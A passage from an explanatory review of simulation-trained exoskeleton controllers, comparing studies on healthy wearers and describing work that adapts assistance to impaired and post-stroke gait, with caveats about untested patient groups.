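| Luo and colleagues | Walking, running and climbing stairs | 170 cm and 72 kg, with varied muscle strength | Yes, while following recorded movements | 11 able-bodied adults, aged 22 to 34 |
| Park and colleagues | Walking at 0.7 to 1.5 m/s on slopes of up to 5° | 74.5 kg | Yes | 5 unimpaired people |
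| Yuan and colleagues, staged training | Level walking at 1.25 m/s | One healthy body | Yes, with the hips free to move differently | 8 healthy adults, aged 18 to 44 |
| Yuan and colleagues, *UniExo* | Walking, turning, running and walking backwards on flat ground | One healthy body, with varied hip readings | Yes | 6 people, average age 23 |
| Tagliaferri and Kang | Standing while the floor jerks backwards | 168 cm and 74.5 kg | No, it only reacts | 5 healthy adults, average age 24 |

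Agents in the cooking game often did badly with strangers after practising with a single partner, but these controllers transferred well from a single simulated body, probably because healthy people walk in much the same way. Walking also doesn't require agreeing on an arbitrary convention, such as which way to go round a kitchen, and a controller that follows the hip's movement adjusts automatically to a slightly different stride. This advantage is much weaker for people whose gait differs from the simulated one. A controller that pushes the hip in whatever direction it is already moving could also strengthen a spasm or a stumble.

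### People with impaired gait

Researchers have begun to simulate such people. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) describes how to train assistance for a specific impaired gait by adjusting the simulated body. As with the caregiving robot's simulated patients, the designers must choose which limitations to include. According to the paper, earlier controllers trained in simulation that worked on real people had assisted only the hips of healthy participants.

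Ou, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation*, trained a controller on artificial gaits and then adapted it to recordings of 50 stroke survivors. They made more than 2,000 artificial gaits by altering healthy ones. For example, they reduced the size of a joint's movement to imitate weakness, and they narrowed the joint's range and shifted its centre to imitate stiffness. When adapting the controller to the patients' recordings, they adjusted only its last layers.

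For each joint, the controller chooses a number β between 0 and 1 and aims for the angle

q_patient + β · (q_healthy − q_patient).

If the patient's hip would be at 20 degrees and the healthy reference is 30, a β of 0.5 gives a target of 25. The target always lies between the patient's usual movement and a healthy one. This is a sensible limit on the device's targets, though it doesn't guarantee that a particular patient can follow them safely.

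The adjusted controller's total tracking error was about a fifth lower than when a controller was trained from scratch. The test used recorded movements instead of patients, so nobody felt the device or responded to it. The result shows that the controller can adapt its targets to different gaits, but not whether stroke survivors would walk better with it.

In 2024, Hao Su, the senior author of the *Nature* study, said in University of Michigan Robotics' *simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* that his team was in the early stages of testing the method with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy. The experiments with real wearers described above included no older adults and no one reported to have impaired gait. The oldest wearer in the *Nature* and staged-training experiments, which measured energy use, was 44.
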